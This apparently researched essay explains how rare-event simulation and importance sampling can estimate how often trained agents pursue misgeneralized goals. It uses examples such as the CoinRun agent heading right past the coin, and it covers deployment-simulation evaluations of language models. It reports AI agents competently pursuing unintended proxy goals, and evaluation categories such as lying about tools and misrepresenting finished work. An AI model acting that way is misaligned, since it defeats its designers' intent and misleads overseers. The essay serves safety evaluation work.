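# Rare-event simulation for finding situations where an AI's learned goal diverges from the intended one

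## Rare failures, wrong goals and the cost of plain sampling

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events that an ordinary simulation almost never produces. Engineers use it to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail in an earthquake, or two aircraft are to collide, when the probability may be one in a hundred million or less. The methods steer a simulation toward failure and then correct the estimate to account for the steering.

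Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system trained on correct feedback stays capable when its situation changes but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. If the situations that expose the wrong goal seldom come up in testing, the tester faces the same problem as an engineer studying rare bridge failures, and the same rare-event simulation methods might help. Most experiments that apply these methods to AI count crashes, falls or harmful outputs, so it is still largely unknown how well they detect wrong goals.

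### The CoinRun agent

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents to play the platform game CoinRun by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level afresh, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

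The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, but "get the coin" (the true goal) and "go right" (a proxy goal) call for the same behaviour in the training levels, and the agent learned the second. Langosco and colleagues also checked whether "go to the end wall" might better describe what the agent had learned. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. "Goal" here describes behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit with a definition that does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

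Their paper also has a clear example of how pursuing a wrong goal differs from ordinary incompetence. An agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it learns by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles and followed the bot, collecting repeated penalties even though it could observe its own past reward. This failure of goal was worse than incompetence, because the agent scored well below zero, while one that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

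A score alone may not show whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or is simply unskilled. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later team repeated the training with the coin always at the right, then tested the agent on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The team thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could plausibly explain the gap. The coin often lies on the way, so an agent that ignores it still collects it about half the time. A tester who saw only the 59% would probably conclude that the agent was mediocre at platform games.

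Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem by counting two kinds of failure separately. They measured deaths and stalls on levels with the coin in its usual place. On levels where the coin had been moved, they counted the runs in which the agent missed it but still reached the end. Estimating the probability of goal misgeneralization requires separating the two kinds of failure in a similar way.

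### Why the telling situations can be rare

Once the coin's position is random, a handful of levels is enough to see the CoinRun agent's wrong goal. How rare the failure is depends on the mix of situations the tester samples from.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how a wrong goal, or proxy goal, can survive training even when training contains evidence against it. A situation is "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal there gives a clearly worse result by the true goal. Suppose one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, and the return from each level lies between 0 and 1. Following the proxy goal everywhere then lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.001. Training finds only an approximately optimal agent, so it can fail to correct such a small shortfall. If most situations after deployment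 are distinguishing, the same agent will fail constantly.

The share of atypical training levels needed to prevent a wrong goal depends on the task. In one set of maze experiments, a mouse should find a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. Standard training kept producing mice that headed for the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. In a variant where the cheese usually sits on a dish, about 1% was enough. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when coins were randomly placed in just 2% of levels. Rare-event methods can find failures when the share is above zero but below the task's threshold, because the wrong goal persists and the situations that would expose it still occur, though seldom. If the share is exactly zero, sampling from the same mix will never produce a failure, so the tester has to change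 the mix.

An agent can also cause the change through its own actions. In Monster Gridworld, an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroys all the monsters and then keeps collecting shields it no longer needs when it could be collecting apples. A test made of 25-step episodes would rarely include the period after the last monster is destroyed.

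Under the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Maximilian Kaufmann asked whether the early examples had taken much "coaxing". Rohin Shah, answering from memory, said that the two found in existing systems, the sphere-visiting agent and the language model InstructGPT, had taken none. An example in which a language model asks needless questions before doing a sum worked immediately. Monster Gridworld took a good deal of adjustment. At first the agent outran the monsters, so the team made them faster, and at another stage the agent wandered about without planning a path. Many other attempts were left out of the paper. In one of them, a model summarising essays sometimes invented facts, but overall it seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

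This is weak evidence about rarity, because much of the tuning went into making small agents competent at all. InstructGPT is also a doubtful case, because its human raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so its detailed answers to harmful questions may have been rated highly in training. The more useful lesson is that the researchers designed the hand-built examples around a guess about the proxy goal, and a tester with no such guess has to search.

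### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling, also known as naive Monte Carlo, measures a failure probability by drawing situations at random, running the agent in each, and counting the failures. The situations come from a reference distribution, and the failure probability is defined only relative to that distribution.

Let p be the true probability of failure and suppose k of n independent runs fail. The estimate is k/n. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

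relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) for small p.

Reaching a relative error δ takes about n = 1/(pδ²) runs. With p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10%, that is 10⁸ runs, which would take a single machine a little over three years at one second per run. The expected number of failures is np, so a 10% error takes about 100 observed failures and a 1% error about 10,000, however rare the event, but each failure takes 1/p runs on average.

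An advantage of plain sampling, which Beck and Zuev (2015) stress in *Rare Event Simulation*, is that its error formula includes neither the number of variables that describe a situation nor the shape of the failure region, the set of situations that count as failures. The region could be scattered or even fractal and the accuracy would be the same. Faster methods tend to depend to some extent on the number of variables or the shape of the region.

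Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, point out that if there are too few runs and none fails, the usual formula gives a confidence interval from 0 to 0. If one run happens to fail early, the estimate is far too high. For example, if the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶ and the tester does 10,000 runs, about 99 times in 100 no run fails and the tester reports zero. Otherwise, the tester nearly always sees one failure and reports a rate a hundred times too high.

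A clean record does support an upper bound on the failure rate p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. So by this "rule of three", n clean runs support the claim that p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The bound also holds only for the reference distribution. If every CoinRun level tested has the coin at the far right, clean runs give no bound on the failure rate in levels with the coin elsewhere.

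Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how much testing plain sampling can require in practice. They imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need some 300 million accident-free test miles to show that its car is worth putting on the road. They also tested a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 50,000 episodes would miss the problem more often than not, and even a test of 300,000 would record no falls about one time in fifteen. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training, plain sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36.

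These falls have nothing to do with goals, but the same arithmetic applies to any event a tester can recognise. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 100,000, the smallest nonzero share of distinguishing levels in the maze experiments, and the agent ignores and misses it in four out of ten such levels. Then p is 4 × 10⁻⁶. A test of 10,000 levels has a 96% chance of producing no such failures, and estimating p to within 10% takes 25 million levels. If the coin were always out of place, the same agent would fail 40% of the time.

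### Finding one failure and estimating how many

Uesato and colleagues distinguish failure search from risk estimation. Failure search ends at the first failed run and is measured by the number of runs needed to reach it. Risk estimation must produce an estimate close to the failure probability p, for example within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

They trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure and used it to steer both jobs. The gains were very different:

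| Agent | Job | Episodes, plain sampling | Episodes, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Find one failure (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | Estimate p within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving | Find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving | Estimate p within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, steering reduced the simulation needed to find failures by a factor of about 3,000, but reduced the simulation needed to estimate their probability by a factor of only 34. A search can keep returning to the same weak spot, whereas an estimate requires enough samples from every part of the failure region, because it leaves out any kind of failure that is never sampled.

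Testers can't read the actual failure rate directly from a steered search. The search found a failure about once in 33 episodes, while the humanoid's actual rate was about one in 110,000. To estimate the actual rate from the search, the tester has to weight each run by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the steering.

Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur both matter for goals, but they inform different decisions. One level in which the agent runs past a coin it could easily have reached is good evidence that it has learned the wrong goal, and that may be all a developer needs to change the training. A decision about deployment also depends on how often such levels will come up. A steered search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because it may have looked in the wrong places, and the rule of three applies only to runs drawn from the reference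 distribution.

### Where the tools come from

Physicists needed these methods first, to simulate radiation shields. The better a shield works, the fewer simulated particles get through it, and the less we learn from plain simulation. Importance sampling means drawing from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the idea in two papers from June 1949 by Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel. Both belonged to a group studying how thick shields weaken neutrons and gamma rays. They first called the method "quota sampling", a name statisticians already used for something else.

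The other main method, splitting, copies the simulated runs that get closest to failure. A fluid-dynamics paper, *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), credits it to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (1996) lists uses in 1970 and 1979, so the 2020 paper slightly overstates its case when it says the method was mostly forgotten until the 1990s. A version called RESTART revived splitting in 1991 for computer and communication systems, where engineers study queues to estimate how often a buffer overflows and the network loses data. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) reports that particle transport was still the main application, though others had used splitting to estimate how often aircraft come too close to each other. Structural engineers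 also need to estimate how often buildings and bridges fail in earthquakes.

These fields start with advantages that a tester of AI systems may lack. A structural engineer has a probability model of ground motion and can measure how far a building swayed in a simulated earthquake that it survived. Similarly, a queue that is nine tenths full is closer to overflowing than an empty one. When an agent picks up the coin, the tester has no such measure of how close it came to ignoring the coin. The lack of a graded signal is already a problem when testing for falls and crashes. Uesato and colleagues set aside two classical techniques because their failure signal was only yes or no. With goals, someone must also decide whether a bad run came from a wrong goal or a lack of skill, and must choose a distribution of future situations that nobody has yet observed. Whether the tools transfer therefore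 depends first on whether a tester can define an event to count.

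## Turning goal divergence into an event that can be counted

Before a tester can count failures, someone has to decide what varies from run to run, how likely each variation is, and which runs count as failures. Let θ be a situation drawn from the reference distribution, and let q(θ) be the chance that a run of the agent in that situation counts as a failure. The number to estimate is the average of q over the reference distribution:

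p = E[q(θ)].

For learned goals all three questions are open, and different reasonable answers can move p by several orders of magnitude.

### What varies

Some agents always act the same way in the same situation, so whether they fail depends only on which situation comes up. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so even a fixed prompt can lead to many different outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study only the randomness in the model's output, holding the input fixed and estimating how often the model fails. They study such rare failures because, with a billion users running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times.

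The same p can describe very different agents. With p = 10⁻⁶, an agent might fail every time in one situation per million, or it might fail once in a million runs in every situation. The first pattern is what a wrong goal would tend to produce, while the second looks more like an occasional slip. They also call for different sampling plans. If a tester draws n situations and runs the agent m times in each, the variance of the estimate is

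Var[q(θ)]/n + E[q(θ)(1 − q(θ))]/(nm).

When q is always 0 or 1, the second term vanishes and repeated runs in the same situation add nothing. The first term vanishes when q is the same everywhere, and then only the total number of runs matters. A tester looking for wrong goals should therefore use most runs on new situations and repeat runs only to check a suspicious situation.

This choice also includes the length of a run, because the Monster Gridworld agent's fault shows only after it has destroyed the monsters. The value of p applies to one trained agent. Retraining with a different random seed can produce an agent with a different goal, so a low p for the original agent is weak evidence about the retrained one.

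### Levels, goals and Theorem 1

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the most useful formal account of situations that expose a wrong goal. They call each situation a level, which in their maze fixes the walls, the mouse's starting point and the cheese's position. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The true goal R gives the mouse 1 point for reaching the cheese. The proxy goal R̃ would give it 1 point the first time it reaches the top left corner, but the mouse never trains on that reward.

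V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, measured by the true goal. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a mouse that reaches the cheese in d steps earns γ^(d−1). The policy's regret is the best achievable return in that level minus V(π; θ).

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return under the true goal more than C below the best possible. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing under the true goal.

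The words "at least one" produce some odd cases. If walls seal off the corner, every policy scores zero on the proxy goal, so all policies tie for best, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a mouse that seeks the corner might reach the cheese by accident while looking for a way through. If walls seal off the cheese instead, every policy scores zero on the true goal, so the level cannot count as distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ignore these cases when they count levels and only check whether the cheese is in the corner.

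Other tasks are harder to classify. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, but the proxy goal also rewards collecting keys. The two goals mostly agree when there are 3 keys and 10 chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse pursuing the proxy goal usually takes long detours, but it does no worse if all the keys happen to lie on the best route between the chests.

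In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Theorem 1 applies when returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, where its average return under the true goal is more than βC below the best possible.

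The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal everywhere and does so in a way that loses more than C under the true goal in distinguishing levels. As in the earlier example of one level in a thousand, its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. After the shift, it loses more than C in a share β of levels. For example, with α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy is on average at most 0.005 short of optimal in training and more than 0.45 short in deployment.

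This result shows that the bad policy exists among those that training would accept. The theorem does not give the probability that a given agent has a wrong goal, because it does not account for which solutions the network and training method tend to produce.

### A correct number for the wrong distribution

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction f of distinguishing levels and never fails elsewhere. Its failure probability is αf in training and, if the mix of distinguishing levels stays the same, βf after deployment. If α = 10⁻⁵, β = 0.99 and the agent fails in every distinguishing level, its failure probability is 10⁻⁵ in training and 0.99 after deployment.

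Both are correct, but a tester could estimate the first to within 1% and still be wrong about deployment by a factor of 99,000. Better sampling would not reduce this error, which comes from the choice of reference distribution.

Reporting f and the share of distinguishing levels separately is more informative, where possible. A tester can measure f by building distinguishing levels and running the agent in them, and can often work out α from the program that generates the training levels, but β is a forecast about the world. However, f depends on which distinguishing levels the tester builds, since a mouse may find cheese one step from the corner but ignore cheese on the far side of the maze. Separate reporting also requires knowing which levels are distinguishing, and therefore having some idea of the proxy goal. A tester without that knowledge can report only p, with a careful description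 of the distribution behind it.

For language models, the best available reference distribution is probably recent use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, stops each one after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply, which another model grades. The paper compares the results with those from "challenging prompts", prompts from real use that had previously led a model to misbehave.

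The two sets give very different pictures of the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

| Category | Actual use after release, failures per 100,000 replies | Challenging prompts, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 → 11.4 | 7.7% → 0.0% |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

GPT-5.4's rate of hateful content on the challenging prompts is almost 150 times its rate in actual use. For violent wrongdoing, the rate fell in actual use but rose on the challenging prompts. Across three releases, the actual rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulated deployments predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the challenging prompts predicted it in 7.

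Difficult prompts are still useful for finding failures, but their failure rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Samples of real conversations are selective too. Williams and colleagues exclude business customers, API use, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so most of their rates apply only to the remaining ChatGPT use. They also caution that their forecasts depend on the sampled traffic and may not hold if model capabilities change suddenly.

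Outside testers rarely have such records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the actual ones. In the six categories closest to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. These experiments count bad replies and do not test for a learned goal. But a wrong goal would probably matter most in agentic work, where predictions from the old conversations were least accurate.

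### What counts as a failure

The simplest event is behaviour that fits a named proxy goal, as in the CoinRun count of runs that miss the coin but reach the end. Langosco and colleagues used a similar test in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials where the red line didn't block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to follow colour. The test is easy to score because it offers a choice between two candidate goals. An agent with a third goal could pass the test, or could just look clumsy.

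For each run, the formal definition from Langosco and colleagues compares how probable the behaviour would be for an "agent" pursuing some reward function with how probable it would be for a "device" mechanically following some rule. Each probability is an average over a list of candidate reward functions or rules, with prior weights. An agent misgeneralizes if its reward is low and, on average across its runs, its behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device one. A tester doesn't have to name a single proxy goal but does need the list of reward functions, and a goal missing from the list may go unnoticed or be mistaken for the most similar goal on it. One way to get the probabilities is to train an agent on every candidate reward, which Langosco and colleagues call intractable.

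Defining the event as high regret combined with retained competence requires no list. However, the tester needs a reliable way to score behavior by the true goal in unusual situations, where designers may not have thought the score through. The tester also needs to know the best achievable return. A shortest-path algorithm gives this exactly in the maze, but the tester would have to estimate it in most realistic tasks.

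The threshold also needs care, because a fixed cutoff on regret can classify the same behavior differently depending on how far away the cheese is. If γ = 0.95 and a failure is any regret above 0.5, a mouse that ignores cheese 5 steps away has a regret of 0.81 and counts as a failure, while one that ignores cheese 20 steps away has a regret of 0.38 and doesn't. Dividing regret by the best achievable return fixes this particular problem, since both mice then score 1.

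Competence is harder to determine. Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, a condition missing from Langosco and colleagues' definition. Their provisional test is whether a little tuning, by prompting or by training on a small amount of data, quickly gets the system to do the task well. That might work for a type of situation, but repeating it for every failed run would take a lot of work. In CoinRun, reaching the end alive is a convenient sign of skill because the tester already suspects that the agent's goal is to go right. Without a suspected goal, the tester has to look for general skills such as avoiding hazards, and will miss an agent whose skills show only when it pursues a goal nobody thought to measure.

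Regret also mixes up disappointing outcomes with harmful ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that earlier work on goal misgeneralization never formally fixed what counts as low reward. They propose two reference values. The *baseline value* is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is usually much worse. An expected return V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

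V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In the worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is half-catastrophic (η = 0.5) when its value is about 3.9 or lower.

By this standard, the mouse in the corner does no harm. Its regret is as high as possible, but it earns 0, the same as if there were no mouse. The sphere-visiting agent that follows a bad guide does do harm, because it scores well below an agent that does nothing. A tester has to decide whether to count wrong goals or the damage they cause. Marklund and colleagues' definition applies to expected performance, so using it to label single runs would extend it.

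The remaining option is to ask a judge, usually another language model, whether the behaviour was acceptable. This works for tasks with no reward function or computable optimum. Williams and colleagues wrote a separate grading prompt for each of 20 categories. Sheahan and Carroll also tried an open question, asking GPT-5.4 whether a reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without supplying a list. An open question can catch a failure that nobody had named, but it makes the event depend on the judge's own standards. A judge also works from the transcript, so it can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same words. Seeing the model's private reasoning can help. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it, the average error in predicted rates across their misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

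For a simulated agent with a known task, regret plus a competence check is probably the best starting point when the proxy goal is unknown. Once a search finds a candidate goal, the tester can define a more specific event based on that goal and count again.

### Separating the event from the search score

Many classical methods use one graded score both to define the event and to identify runs that came close to it. The event occurs when the score exceeds a threshold, as when a queue exceeds its capacity. Yang and colleagues argue for separating these two uses in language models. The risk that matters determines a yes-or-no event, and the tester can choose any convenient score to guide the search.

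The ideal score is the probability that a run will end in failure, given what has happened so far. Computing it requires adding up all the ways the run could continue. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Before the run starts, the ideal score equals the overall failure probability, so anyone who could compute it would not need to search.

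Any practical score is therefore a rough substitute. If it also defines the event, its faults become errors in the estimate. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data. A score based on how likely the agent is to issue a delete command is useful for searching, because every such failure includes that command. But it would be wrong as a definition of the failure, since many delete commands are harmless. A search score that is too broad wastes runs on harmless cases, but one that is too narrow is more dangerous because it can steer the search away from a whole class of failures.

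The same division between event and search score works for goals. In CoinRun, the event could be the agent finishing the level without collecting a reachable coin, while the search score is the coin's distance from the usual route to the end. A large distance only makes a level worth testing, and the event doesn't count until the agent skips the coin and finishes.

### One run or a pattern

Saying that an agent has a goal is a claim about what it would do across many situations, so a single run may not be enough to show one. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using an average over runs. To account for coins touched by accident, they calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their trained agent misgeneralized less often than this baseline implied, possibly because it had a slight tendency to move toward the coin.

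Goals can also differ by degree. Shah and colleagues describe the agent trained on short episodes in Monster Gridworld as lying on a spectrum between collecting shields only when monsters are around and always preferring shields to apples. Defining divergence as a yes-or-no event requires choosing a threshold on such a spectrum.

A single clear miss is still strong evidence. Suppose a sound coin-seeking agent misses an easily reachable coin 2% of the time through clumsiness, while an agent that has learned to go right misses it 95% of the time. Suppose also that the tester initially believes one agent in a thousand has learned to go right. By Bayes' rule, one miss raises the probability that the tested agent is one of these from 0.1% to about 4.5%. A second miss in a fresh level raises it to 69%, and a third to 99%.

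These figures assume that the tester chose the levels without knowing how the agent would do. A steered search picks out levels because the agent failed there, and an agent that seeks the coin but is clumsy would miss it in about 20 of every thousand levels. The tester can guard against this by making the event a property of the situation. For example, a level might count only if the agent misses the coin in at least 8 of 10 fresh runs, with the coin and obstacles shifted slightly each time. If slips are independent, an agent with a 2% slip rate would meet this criterion in about one in a trillion levels, while the agent that goes right would meet it 99% of the time. Slips may not be independent, since one confusing obstacle could trip a coin-seeking agent in all ten runs, so the level should change a little between runs.

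Even a clear pattern of behaviour may fit several goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system trained on correct labels to say whether computer code works. It could learn to predict the truth or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both goals fit the training labels perfectly, but they lead to different answers on code written to fool the engineer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result by Amin and Singh that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle. The result relies on strong assumptions: the observer sees everything and can design new environments at will, and the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with attributing goals from internal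 states as well as from behaviour, so looking inside the system may not settle the question either.

A tester can count departures from the intended goal without knowing which goal has replaced it. The tester then estimates the probability that the AI acts competently but in a way that defeats the intended goal. Any conclusion about which goal replaced it is separate and less certain.

### A judge that is almost always right

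In a game, a program can check whether the agent picked up the coin. If a judge has to decide whether the agent failed, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one good run in 10,000. In a million runs it will flag about one real failure and 100 good runs, so the estimated failure rate is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times too high. More runs would reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias. Missed failures distort the estimate much less. A judge that missed 30% of failures but never flagged a good run would underestimate the rate by only 30%.

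Rare-event methods don't remove the judge's false flags. Reweighting a steered search corrects for the steering, so it recovers the probability that the judge flags an ordinary run, which is still 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Steering by the judge's verdict can make the problem worse in practice, because most of its flags are mistakes and the search will learn to produce runs that trigger them.

To correct for false positives by subtracting their rate, the tester would have to know that rate extremely precisely. Estimating p to within 10% requires an error in the false-positive rate below about 10⁻⁷, which is a tenth of a percent of the rate itself. By the formula for plain sampling, that precision takes about 10¹⁰ runs already known to be good.

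One in 10,000 is also an optimistic figure for some judgements. When Williams and colleagues asked a model whether conversations were real or part of a test, it labelled 5.38% of the real ones as tests. Many of these came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The study's misbehaviour graders have a different task and may be far more accurate, but even one false flag per 100,000 replies would account for more than a quarter of the self-harm rate reported for GPT-5.4, which is 3.7 per 100,000. The predicted and actual rates correlate strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this doesn't establish that the graders are accurate, because the same graders produced both sets of numbers.

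A more practical remedy is to check a random sample of the flagged runs with a slower, more reliable method, such as human review or the repeated runs described above. If one flag in 101 is real, estimating that fraction to within 10% takes about 10,000 checks. A second, faster judge could filter the flags first. If its false-positive rate were 1% and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, it would leave about one false flag for each real one. But two judges built on similar models will probably share some mistakes, so some false flags would pass both.

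## Importance sampling: how it works and what its guarantees assume

In a standard textbook example, importance sampling cuts the number of samples needed from about 350 million to 570. Proofs of reductions this large require knowing a good deal in advance about where the failures are, and people seldom know this for a trained agent.

### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let x stand for everything random in a run: the level, and any chance events in the environment or the agent's choices. The reference distribution gives x a probability density f(x), and I(x) is 1 if the run counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws n runs from a proposal distribution with density g(x) and computes

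estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/g(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the reference distribution gets a weight of 1/1000.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because the g in the weight cancels the g in the sampling:

E[w(x)I(x)] = ∫ g(x) · (f(x)/g(x)) · I(x) dx = ∫ f(x)I(x) dx = p.

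The cancellation works only if g(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible under f. If the proposal never puts the coin on the upper platforms, the estimate leaves out every failure there, no matter how many runs the tester does. g can be zero where no run can fail.

One proposal has no sampling error at all. It is the reference distribution restricted to failures,

g*(x) = f(x)I(x)/p.

Every draw from g* is a failure with weight exactly p, so a single run gives p. But computing the weight requires knowing p already. Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, notes that using this proposal amounts to evaluating p directly, and sampling is used because that is difficult. A tester could draw from g* by running the agent normally and discarding the successes, but that takes 1/p runs on average for each failure.

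L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues give a step-by-step form of the ideal proposal in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*. Its probability of moving from one state to another is the original probability multiplied by the chance of eventual failure from the new state, divided by the chance of eventual failure from the old one. Suppose an agent at a junction turns left 1% of the time, and fails half the time after turning left but only once in 10,000 runs after turning right. The ideal proposal would send it left 98% of the time. To work this out at every junction, the tester would need the failure probability from every state, which is the same uncomputable score that would make searching unnecessary. Useful proposals therefore approximate the ideal one.

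### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts, which they call event scarcity and weight dispersion:

variance = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the probability that a run drawn from the proposal fails. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the true mix. It is the average of (s − 1)² over the proposal's failures, where s is a failure's true share of all failures divided by its share under the proposal.

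Event scarcity, (1 − r)/r, is the plain-sampling formula with r in place of p. It falls from 99 when 1% of the proposal's runs fail to 1 when half do, so raising r much further gains little. Weight dispersion, D/r, is zero only if the proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor.

Suppose half of an agent's failures happen when the coin is above the agent's usual route and half when it is below. If half the proposal's runs fail, and the two kinds of failure are equally common among them, reaching a 10% relative error takes about 100 runs. If 99% of the proposal's failures instead have the coin above the route, half the runs still fail, but D is about 24 and the same accuracy takes about 4,950 runs. A search that aims only for more failures can easily produce this kind of proposal.

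### The tail of a normal distribution

Suppose Z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) and a failure occurs when Z > 5. The probability of failure is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

Instead, draw from a normal distribution with mean 5 and the same variance. Half the draws are now failures, and the weight of a draw x is

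w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

This is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6. The variance depends on the average of w² over the failures, and completing the square in the exponent gives

E[w²I] = e²⁵ × P(Z > 10) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹³.

Dividing by p², which is about 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, gives 6.68. Subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of a single draw, 5.68, so reaching a 10% relative error takes 5.68/0.01, or about 570 draws. Event scarcity accounts for 1 of the 5.68 and weight dispersion for the other 4.68.

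The same calculation for other means shows how easily a proposal can go too far:

| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws above 5 | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.00003% | 350,000,000 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 7 | 97.7% | 4,000 |
| 10 | 99.99997% | 120,000,000 |

When the proposal's mean is 10, practically every draw is a failure, but the estimate still needs nearly as many draws as plain sampling. About 93% of the true failure probability lies between 5 and 5.5, and this proposal almost never draws from that range.

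### Efficiency as failures get rarer

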